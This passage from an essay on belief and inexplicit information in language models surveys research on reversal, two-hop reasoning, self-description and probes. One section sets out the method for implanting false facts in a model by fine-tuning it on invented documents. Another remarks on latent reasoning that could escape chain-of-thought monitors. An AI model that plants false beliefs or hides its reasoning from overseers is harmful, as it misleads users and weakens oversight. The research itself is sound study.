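Many recent robots use a single network that controls the arm based on camera images and a written instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests such networks by moving the object they have to pick up. When the shift was small, the arm often reached for where the object had been in training. Beyond a shift of 0.2 units in the simulator, the success rates of both networks tested dropped sharply to zero. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that two other versions failed every time on all five tasks when two objects swapped places.

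*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) distinguishes the ability to grasp an object from the ability to grasp the right one. Its robots had practised with every object and in every part of the workspace, but not with every combination of the two. They succeeded 44% of the time with combinations from training and 0% with new ones, although they often still grasped some object. Ten times as much training data brought no meaningful improvement when the objects could be anywhere.

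These tests mostly record behavior, and the taxi model shows why behavior isn't enough to establish that the robots have no information about where the objects really are. A network might detect an object's new position and still send the arm to the old one. The failures do show that the new position doesn't control the arm, which is what matters to someone using the robot.

Newer methods do better. *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026) reports a robot that succeeded in 90.8% of trials in familiar scenes, 89.2% with reworded instructions, 81.7% with changed objects and 37.5% in changed environments, where an earlier method managed only 6.7%. Training and design therefore partly determine how much a robot depends on its surroundings, and a robot can depend heavily on one regularity and hardly at all on another.

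*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that could choose between tools, and paired a formatting tag in the prompt with questions that called for a search. When at least 80% of the tagged training examples called for a search, the agents also searched when the tag appeared on mathematics problems. At 70% or below, this habit largely disappeared. Rewarding agents for using a tool only when they needed it almost eliminated the habit, even when the tag was a strong cue. In CoinRun, by contrast, exceptions in only 2% of levels made a large difference, so there is probably no single threshold of reliability above which systems come to depend on a regularity.

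*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that image models often came to rely on a texture if it reliably indicated the right answer early in training. Making the texture less reliable at that stage helped, but later training on pictures in which it was reliable could quickly undo the benefit.

### How a cricket finds a mate

Animals rely on their surroundings in similar ways. A female cricket finds a male of her own species by walking towards his song. Her body greatly simplifies the steps this seems to require: recognising the song, working out where it comes from and planning a route.

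As *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* explains, she has an eardrum on each front leg, and a tube connects the two. Sound reaches each eardrum directly and also through the tube from the other side. Webb and Reeve, in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*, describe a robot that imitates this by subtracting a delayed signal from a direct one. For a pure tone of frequency *f*, the result has the strength

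2 |sin(π*f*τ)|,

where τ is the difference between the two arrival times.

Suppose a song at 4.7 kHz comes from the left. One cycle lasts about 213 microseconds. For simplicity, assume that sound takes a quarter of a cycle, about 53 microseconds, to travel between the ears, and the same time to pass through the tube. At the left ear, the sound through the tube arrives half a cycle after the direct sound, so the strength is 2. At the right ear, both arrive together, so the strength is 0. The difference determines which way she turns. For a tone at twice that frequency, the strength is 0 at both ears, so the same arrangement gives no direction. When Webb and Reeve played their robot two songs at once, it was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, although it had no separate filter for frequency and no mechanism for choosing.

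A female cricket's eardrums connect to a few nerve cells that control turning, and she turns towards the side where these cells are more active. Their activity fades at a rate that suits the song of her species. She can therefore reach a male without planning a route, by correcting her course each time the song repeats.

She finds a male because males of her species make this sound and other things nearby generally don't. A loudspeaker playing the right song could lead her to a place with no male, and changing the song can make her miss a real one. *Tolerant pattern recognition* notes that echoes can distort the rhythm so much that females stop responding, though its own experiments found that females tolerate some distortion.

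Webb argues in *View From the Boundary* (2001) that the terms "representation" and "information processing" can be misleading for mechanisms like this one. In discussing her work, the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that crickets seem to succeed without "anything really worth calling internal representations". Spitzer disagrees, and thinks Clark has only explicit representations in mind. She thinks the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because natural selection favored it for doing this.

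Spitzer's appeal to natural selection has the clear advantage of explaining why walking to a loudspeaker counts as a mistake, just as Cummins's purpose explains why directions to the bus depot were wrong. But she also treats anything that conveys information as a representation of some sort. Under so broad a definition, Clark could hardly have been right about any animal that responds to its surroundings.

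Clark may still have gone too far. Greater activity in the nerve cells on the left is a physical state that the turning machinery responds to, so it is plausibly an explicit representation that the sound is stronger on the left. But no cell needs to represent that the sound comes from a male of her species. She can act successfully on that information because, where crickets live, the sounds her ears and nerve cells respond to best usually do come from such males.

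## Experiments on whether stored information works as a premise

A female cricket uses the information that a song comes from a male of her species only to walk towards the song. By contrast, Cummins requires that a system can use a belief as a premise in its reasoning and revise it in the light of evidence. Researchers can test language models for something close to both abilities. They usually train a model on facts it could not have learned before, so that the facts are in its weights and not in the prompt. Then they ask questions that require combining those facts with something else, or give the model reasons to abandon them.

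### Facts that work in one direction

If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models make this inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, each in 30 different wordings. The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion weights, answered new questions correctly.

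| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. The same was true of smaller models, and a much larger set of facts did not help. But models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

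Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. This gave 1,573 pairs. When given the parent from each pair, GPT-4 could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without any such training had the same gap.

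The usual explanation is that next-token training works in one direction. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but does not directly reinforce predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer, in which one block of the weight matrix maps names to descriptions and another maps descriptions to names. Training on sentences that put the name first gives the first block nonzero weights but leaves the second at zero.

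Several training methods reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and with the word order reversed but names left intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Other methods hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what these filling-in methods change inside a model. One method raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities to 86.4%, and another raised it to 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the researchers stopped hiding the name, so that the model never had to predict it during training. The models had therefore practised the reversed question in another form, by predicting the name from the description, rather than inferring the reversed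 fact from the original.

The activations fit that interpretation. In both kinds of model, the pattern for a fact was far from the pattern for its reverse, and a probe could not reliably identify whether a step between patterns led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. They note that their probe could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible. If they are right, a model can answer in both directions without the single inner cause that Davies requires for tacit knowledge.

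Models have become better at answering reversed questions since 2023. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 was only somewhat worse at them than at direct questions. But large training sets state many facts in both orders, so a model may do well on well-known facts because it learned each direction from different sentences. The original finding, that training on one order alone does not teach the other, still holds for standard training.

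People also find some sequences harder to recall backwards. Most can't recite the alphabet in reverse at normal speed, but they can work it out by going forwards a few letters at a time. A language model can sometimes do something similar if it can write before answering, for instance by listing directors and checking what each one made.

### Joining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could combine two facts they had learned separately. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires going from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing.

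They made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without the intermediate step written out, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. All four models, including GPT-4o, did well on two-hop questions about these 243 pairs if they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

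The order of the layers may be one reason. A network that looks up Hay's birthplace in layer 10 can't use the result of looking up Russ's spouse in layer 20. But if this were the only problem, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time by chance. The model still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first kind of fact only into the early layers and the second kind only into later ones.

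They suspect that the trouble arises because "Hay" is an output in one fact and an input in the other. Learning who Russ married trains the network to produce a pattern that makes it output "Hay". Learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to the pattern created when "Hay" is the input. In terms of the memory with two facts, the first lookup produces a value, the second needs a key, and nothing in training makes the two alike. Writing the word down solves this because the input layer turns "Hay" into the same vector as in any other text.

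A more recent experiment supports this explanation. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They also built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the intermediate entity to the second run as an ordinary token vector. When trained to predict only the answer, two of the three versions answered almost every question. With the usual training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, although the network still recalled both facts.

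In another of Balesni and colleagues' experiments, however, Llama 3 did sometimes combine two separately learned facts. It learned only the first from fine-tuning, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. It already knew the second, who created Scala, from its original training. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, so if it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, which it could not have done by guessing or by having seen the answers.

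Balesni and colleagues do not know why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Perhaps the model learns to look up facts about Scala from more than one kind of pattern because ordinary text so often requires it to use those facts when the word "Scala" is absent.

Newer models do much better on facts from their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few documents are likely to contain both facts, so it is hard to succeed by remembering the answer. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

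| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The prompt for the two newer models ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which helped them. These numbers add no information about the question but give the network more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in hidden text that the testers could not detect. But the trend has continued, and Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their initial training improves.

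Smaller models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence about Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion weights were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Some failures to combine facts are therefore failures of reasoning, and do not show that information in weights is especially hard to use.

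### What counts as using a premise?

Suppose a model immediately gives the right birthplace for Russ's spouse. Its weights turned "Russ" and "spouse" into a pattern for Hay, then turned "Hay" and "birthplace" into a pattern for the city, Showing. The pattern for Hay is an explicit representation, since later layers use it. But it represents a person, and nothing in the network has to represent the proposition that Russ is married to Hay. The network may just have applied two rules in a row, much as the taxi model seemed to do when it tracked its position over two moves.

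If the model writes "Russ is married to Hay" before it answers, the proposition is explicit, and the model can use it as a premise in the ordinary sense. The weights supplied the sentence, but the model then reasoned from the written text. So neither kind of success shows that information worked as a premise while it was only in the weights.

This standard is arguably too strict, because a network that reliably gets from Russ to Showing is drawing a conclusion that depends on both facts. It is reasonable to call those facts premises, but two-hop questions test only a narrow range of the conclusions that a premise supports. A person who believes that Russ is married to Hay can also conclude that Russ is not a bachelor and that Hay has a spouse. The second conclusion needs the reversed fact, which a model trained on the fact in only one order may be unable to produce.

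A correct answer also does not establish that the model used an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how a Claude model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which showed that the model used the intermediate step. But the same model also had shortcuts that led directly from the question to the answer. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies found that models often retrieve the correct intermediate entity, but later layers fail to use it.

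### Conclusions that no document states

Training can lead a model to conclusions that are in none of the training texts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and one identified only by a label, such as "City 50337". Afterwards, the models could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in, without writing out any reasoning.

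A single distance is not enough to identify the city. A city 344 km from London could be anywhere on a circle. Adding that it is 878 km from Berlin leaves two points, one of them in the sea, and a third distance would determine which is right even without a map of the coast. The models therefore had to combine several documents with the information they already had about the location of Paris.

In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained on input-output pairs from a mathematical function could write its definition and compute its inverse. These abilities were unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated functions.

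Models can do this but fail to work out where Russ's spouse was born, probably because the facts are combined at different times in the two cases. Training adjusts weights to predict all the distances at once, and the easiest way to do so in a network that has already learned the geography of Europe is to make "City 50337" work like "Paris". After that, the network can answer a question about the city's country using only facts about Paris. Nothing in training similarly pushes the network to connect the two facts about Russ and Hay, because it can predict every sentence about them perfectly without doing so.

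On this explanation, the distances were evidence that the training procedure responded to, and the model never used them as premises. Similarly, CHESS could lower a stored number after each loss without having any thought about queens. But the result is more flexible than anything CHESS could have, because the model can use "Paris" in many other inferences.

### Models that describe their own habits

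Betley, Bao and colleagues, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), applied this idea to a model's own behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions about money and similar matters. The training data never described the model or its attitude to risk. Yet when asked about that attitude, the fine-tuned model described it with words like "bold" and rated its own willingness to take risks higher than a model trained on safe choices did. Models trained to write insecure code also tended to describe their code as insecure.

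CHESS had a habit of bringing its queen out early. Nothing in its program stated the habit, and an outsider who had watched it play had to put it into words. GPT-4o also acquired a habit that no training text stated, but it could describe the habit itself, without seeing a record of its choices. If inexplicit information is information that a system acts on but can't express, as CHESS's was, then GPT-4o's information about risk soon stopped being inexplicit.

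The model might examine its own tendencies and report what it finds, or something might cause both the risky choices and the word "bold", without either depending on the other. Wang, Engels and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In many experiments of this type, fine-tuning had nearly the same effect as adding the same vector to the model's activations for every input. They also got the same surprising generalisation by training such a vector directly, without changing the weights.

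For example, suppose the original model scores a gamble at −1 compared with a safe payment, and scores "bold" at −2 compared with "cautious" as a description of itself. It therefore takes the payment and describes itself as cautious. If training adds a vector that raises the score of anything to do with risk by 3, the scores become 2 and 1. The model now gambles and describes itself as bold, without using any of its choices to produce that description.

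One could give CHESS a similar ability. Suppose its routine for scoring moves reads a number called AGGRESSION, and another routine prints "I play aggressively" whenever that number is above 7. Raising the number from 5 to 9 would make CHESS bring its queen out early and print that sentence. This version of CHESS would describe its style correctly, but it would do so from an explicit representation of aggressiveness rather than from the unstated habit.

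The added vector is likewise a pattern in the activations that later layers read, so it is plausibly explicit. Its content is less clear, since it might mean something like "I take risks" or might just promote the idea of risk in general. In the second case, it should also make the model more likely to describe other people as bold. One vector is enough to produce even some habits that depend on a trigger in the prompt, which suggests that quite a crude change can produce impressive behavior.

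A constant push is less likely to explain the results of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and when further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too. Balesni and colleagues report a suggestion that this involves a form of two-hop reasoning, in which a model first works out internally what it would answer and then describes that answer. If so, the model would be using its own disposition to reach a conclusion, though the premise would again be an intermediate result in the activations.

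### Implanting false facts

These experiments bear on Cummins's first condition. Testing the second requires a fact that a model holds and evidence against it. False facts are convenient for this because the model's other information already contains evidence against them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, contradicted recent news or technical knowledge. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

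They compared three ways of implanting each fact. The first was to write 20 persuasive prompts and use the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, the direct weight-editing method that Xu and colleagues had tested on reversed facts. The third was to fine-tune the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

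To measure how deeply the model held a fact, they first checked whether it used the fact in tasks that did not mention it. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompts and the documents usually made the model apply false facts in such tasks, except for the most blatantly false ones, while direct edits mostly failed to do so.

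The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing. Methods like AlphaEdit change a link between a subject and a short answer, while these facts came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to cut into single sentences. But trying many more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. By contrast, using more kinds of documents, with the total held at 40,000, greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other contexts, though it hardly changed its answers to direct questions. This resembles the difference between a network with a shared cause for many answers and one that has memorised a list, although the researchers did not look for the cause.

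### Which facts gave way

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the false fact. They also had another language model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. The claims they gave up were mainly the most blatant falsehoods. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model evidently relied on this information for some tasks but overrode it for others.

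Additional reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models that reached an answer early in their reasoning rarely changed it.

A prompted model may only be supposing that a proposition is true, which Chalmers distinguishes from believing it. Someone might suppose that it is raining, for example, to work out whether a match would be cancelled. Slocum and colleagues told one model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on simple questions, but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents did much better under that instruction, which is evidence that they were not merely pretending.

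*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training a model on documents so that it would adopt whatever facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts still held up less well over several turns of argument than facts trained into the weights.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internals to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. It usually classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe specifically to tell them apart. It detected most of the false ones, but none of those about events after the training data ended and only two of the five that contradicted recent news. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved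 the false facts the probe detected, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

### Does resisting a challenge show belief?

Slocum and colleagues count a model's defending a fact under pressure as a sign of belief, whereas Cummins requires that evidence be able to change what the system holds. A model that insisted on 450°F whatever anyone told it would pass Slocum's test but fail Cummins's. A model can satisfy both only if it resists bad arguments and accepts good ones, and a score for how often it kept the fact does not show which kind of argument it resisted.

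The results show some signs of sensitivity to evidence. False facts were harder to implant when the original model assigned them a lower probability, and that probability explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. So what the weights already contained affected how easily a new fact could be implanted. But this resistance doesn't show that the model weighed evidence, because a system can resist change without weighing reasons.

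A more direct test had a negative result. The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the false fact to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. The source made no difference to how well the model learned the fact, though a person assessing evidence would trust a claim more from a major university than from an unknown source. How clearly and consistently the documents stated the fact did affect how well the model learned it.

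It is also unclear what "revise" should mean for such a system. When a model retracts a false claim during an argument, the evidence has changed the text and the activations but not the information stored in the weights, so the model will make the claim again in the next conversation. Training can change the weights, but it does so by reducing prediction errors, without any part of the model checking the old claim and rejecting it. An AI agent could get closer to ordinary revision by writing a correction in a file that it reads before each task, but that correction would be an explicit representation.

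These models can, however, assess stored information in a way that CHESS could not, since CHESS could not treat its losses as evidence against its queen rule. Once a language model has explicitly stated a claim from its weights, it can reject that claim after comparing it with an argument, even if the rejection lasts only for the conversation.

### Facts a model encodes but does not state

That step can fail even when the weights contain the information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), measured how often this happens in three models. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They calculated this share once with the probabilities the model gives to answers, and once with scores from a probe that reads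 its activations.

Suppose a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the model's own probabilities favor the correct answer in three pairs and the probe does so in five, the model's external knowledge is 0.5 and its internal knowledge is about 0.83. In the experiments, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

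This is close to what Cummins and his colleagues called unexploited content, information that a system has but can't currently use. But the researchers put each candidate answer into the model's input before reading its activations, so the probe shows that the model can process a correct answer differently from a wrong one after reading it, which is easier than producing it. Many people who can't remember an actor's name will recognise it in a list, but until the name comes to mind, they can't use it to work out which other films he was in. A model that never produces the answer has the same difficulty with any question that depends on it.

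## Whether inexplicit information can ground belief: the accounts compared

A model that can recognise a correct answer but never produces it meets only some of our expectations of a believer. To decide whether it believes the answer, we need a theory of belief, and philosophers have several. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that none is universally accepted, although other important concepts in AI, such as deception and intention, depend on belief.

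Four cases help to compare the theories. The first is the circuit tester at its capacitor step, with no stored note that the power supply is good. The second is a delivery robot that follows Cummins's directions to his house. The example uses a robot rather than just the written directions because nobody thinks a sheet of paper has beliefs. The third is CHESS executing its rule about bringing the queen out early. The fourth is a language model whose weights enable it to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, at a time when nobody is asking it where the tower is.

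### Dennett and prediction

According to Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict well by treating you as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Any system that meets this condition "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). The theory fits ordinary practice, since we decide what our friends think without examining their brains.

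Attributing beliefs also has to work better than simpler descriptions. Treating a thermometer as an instrument predicts its reading just as well as saying that it believes it is 20°C. The tester probably fails this requirement too, because a short list of its steps predicts everything it does. The robot behaves as if it believed that Cummins lived at his real address, but only until the town opens the new street. CHESS does best of these three, because a human opponent can't work through its program during a game but can easily use the thought that it wants its queen out early.

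Behavior may not be enough for belief, however. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. Attributing beliefs to the robot would predict its behavior very well, but the scientists' beliefs are responsible for that behavior. CHESS differs from the robot in that its own internal states cause its moves. But the belief about queens was the programmer's, and on Dennett's theory CHESS has it too.

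DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that theories of this type attribute too many mental states to AI. One way to make them stricter is to require that a single belief predict many kinds of behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026) developed such a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

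They then looked for one number *z*, between 0 and 1, that would account for all 16 responses to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. When the instructions imply that the model should act above some probability τ, their equation is

ln(odds of acting) = α + β [ln(odds of *z*) − ln(odds of τ)],

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are constants estimated from the model's behavior. Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and τ is 1/3. If *z* is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, three times the threshold's odds of 0.5. The odds of acting are then 3³ = 27, so the model acts about 96% of the time. If *z* is 0.2, the odds of acting are 0.5³ = 0.125, and it acts about 11% of the time.

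For the most capable models, the number inferred from one kind of response correctly ordered the other kind about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result is meaningful only if the equation is this simple, because a flexible enough formula could derive any behavior from a single number.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief consists in predictability. Their cases also came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't directly test facts held only in the weights. But it suggests what CHESS lacks, since the belief about queens predicts only its opening moves. CHESS wouldn't recommend the policy to a beginner, for example.

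### Fodor and tokens

Fodor thought beliefs had to be causes, and that these causes had to be in the head. The only alternative he saw was a form of behaviorism, which he thought explained nothing. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Fodor's slogan from *Psychosemantics* (1987), "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor meant that when a belief causes an action, a token with the content of that belief must be among the causes.

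He granted that we attribute beliefs where there is no token, but he treated these cases as derivative. He compared belief to water. People once used the word "water" for all sorts of liquids, and chemists then discovered that H₂O was what made them useful for quenching thirst. Pure H₂O became the core case, and muddy water counts as water only because of the H₂O in it. Similarly, the core cases of belief are those in which a token takes part in an episode of thinking. On this view, the remark about the queen is just a loose way of talking.

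None of the four cases is a core case. If someone asks the language model about the tower, its activations might come to contain the right token, but a pattern can stand for Paris without meaning that the tower is in Paris.

The theory has trouble with standing beliefs, which a person has without currently using them. Egan points out that there aren't enough stored symbols for all of them, so followers of Fodor treat most as dispositions. But suppose a quiz contestant hears "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the thought "Paris" comes to her. The natural candidate for the cause of that thought is her standing belief about the tower. If that belief was only a disposition, then according to Fodor's slogan it had no causal role. Egan thought in 1995 that nobody in this tradition had explained how a standing belief could enter into a mental process.

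Chandler tries to give tacit beliefs an explanatory role by appealing to biological function. On this proposal, a system tacitly believes that certain conditions hold if one of its mechanisms works properly only under those conditions and nothing in the system checks for them. If we extend the definition from organisms to machines, the Ariane 5 software tacitly believed that the unprotected value would stay in range.

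The result is stranger for the tester, which would count as *explicitly* believing that the supply is good because it checks the supply before moving on, even though it contains no symbol for this. Chandler prefers to say that the chess program has a tacit desire, because early queen moves are one function of its behavior. That suits the version with the written rule. But Chandler applies it to the version that considers pieces in order of value, where early queen moves were a side effect the programmer was trying to avoid.

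### Schwitzgebel and patterns of disposition

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that having a belief is nothing more than having a certain pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend who buys a pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in their head.

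Schwitzgebel's main argument is that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. If some people had all our dispositions but a very different internal architecture, we could say that they "schmelieve" things rather than believe them. But we would soon want a word for what they and we have in common, and it would be more useful than either narrower word. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word. Critics call it unscientific to ignore the underlying architecture, but he replies that a theory tied to human architecture would rule out aliens and AI as believers before anyone had investigated them.

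The tester, the robot and CHESS each have only a small part of the pattern. A language model may have much more of it. But Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences, such as surprise, in the pattern, so a system without any could be at best a borderline believer. For practical purposes he suggests the term "belief*", which requires the right behavior and inferences but no consciousness, though he expects that people may end up just saying "belief".

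A pattern of dispositions doesn't settle which belief led to a particular action. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, imagine that Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can send e-mail from her office and believes she can talk to her assistant there, and she goes. We ordinarily assume that one of these beliefs might have taken her there while the other played no part. Alice has both sets of dispositions whichever belief it was, so Schwitzgebel would need to add something about what happened on that occasion.

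### Stich, Evans and isolated information

Some information in people's heads affects what they think without being available for general reasoning. In 1978 Stephen Stich used the rules of grammar as an example. Suppose an English speaker's judgments about sentences depend on a certain rule stored in her brain, and she also believes that if English has this rule, a famous linguist is wrong. She won't conclude that the linguist is wrong, because the stored rule affects only her judgments about sentences. Stich concluded that such isolated states are not beliefs.

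Gareth Evans made a similar point in 1981 about a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but she can also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy. The rat's state serves only one purpose, while a belief can combine with other beliefs to serve any number of purposes.

This test clearly excludes the tester, the robot and CHESS, each of which uses its information for only one purpose. The result for weights is mixed, since a model may use one fact in many inferences and be unable to reverse another. Human belief doesn't always meet a strict version of the test either. As Ramsey and colleagues remark, someone can have a long-standing belief that the car keys are in the refrigerator and still search for them in the bedroom. Isolation seems to be a matter of degree, and neither Stich's example nor Evans's settles how much of it rules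 out belief.

The table summarises the verdicts, including Cummins's. Most of the entries apply a theory to a case that its author did not discuss.

| | Tester at capacitor step | Robot with directions | CHESS with queen rule | Fact in a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Probably not | Only while the streets stay the same | Yes, for predicting its openings | Yes, if it predicts many responses |
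| Fodor | No | No | No | Not until a token is active |
| Schwitzgebel | No | No | No | Belief*, if the pattern is broad enough |
| Stich and Evans | No | No | No | Depends on which inferences can use it |
| Cummins | No | No | No | Not while it is only in the weights |

### Beliefs that nobody is using

Ramsey and colleagues point out that most people who know about kangaroos have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they have not thought about it today. For Cummins, a belief requires a representation that exists in the system, can serve as a premise and is open to evidence. Whether a sleeping zoologist meets these conditions depends on how her memory works. If her brain stores something like written sentences, it contains a representation about kangaroos all night. If it stores what she knows in the strengths of connections between neurons, it may contain no such representation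 until something reminds her of kangaroos.

On a strict reading, then, Cummins would need evidence from neuroscience before saying that the sleeping zoologist believes anything about kangaroos. That is hard to accept, because people were confident that sleepers have beliefs long before anyone knew about neurons.

He writes that explicit information depends on which representations "are created or exist in the system at run time", which allows a milder reading. One could count a system as believing something if it can readily represent it when the matter comes up, reason from it, and give it up in the light of evidence. The zoologist meets this condition, and so does the person who has never thought about zebras in overcoats. CHESS still does not, because nothing that happens in a game will make it represent its queen rule. A language model meets the condition for the facts that it can both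 recall and reason from.

### Chalmers: beliefs in weights, judgments in activations

Chalmers uses this distinction in his proposal for interpreting AI systems, in which a network's weights would encode its standing attitudes and its activations its active ones. An attitude is active when, for example, someone considers whether France has won more medals than Australia and decides that it has. He prefers to call the active state a judgment and reserve "belief" for the standing one.

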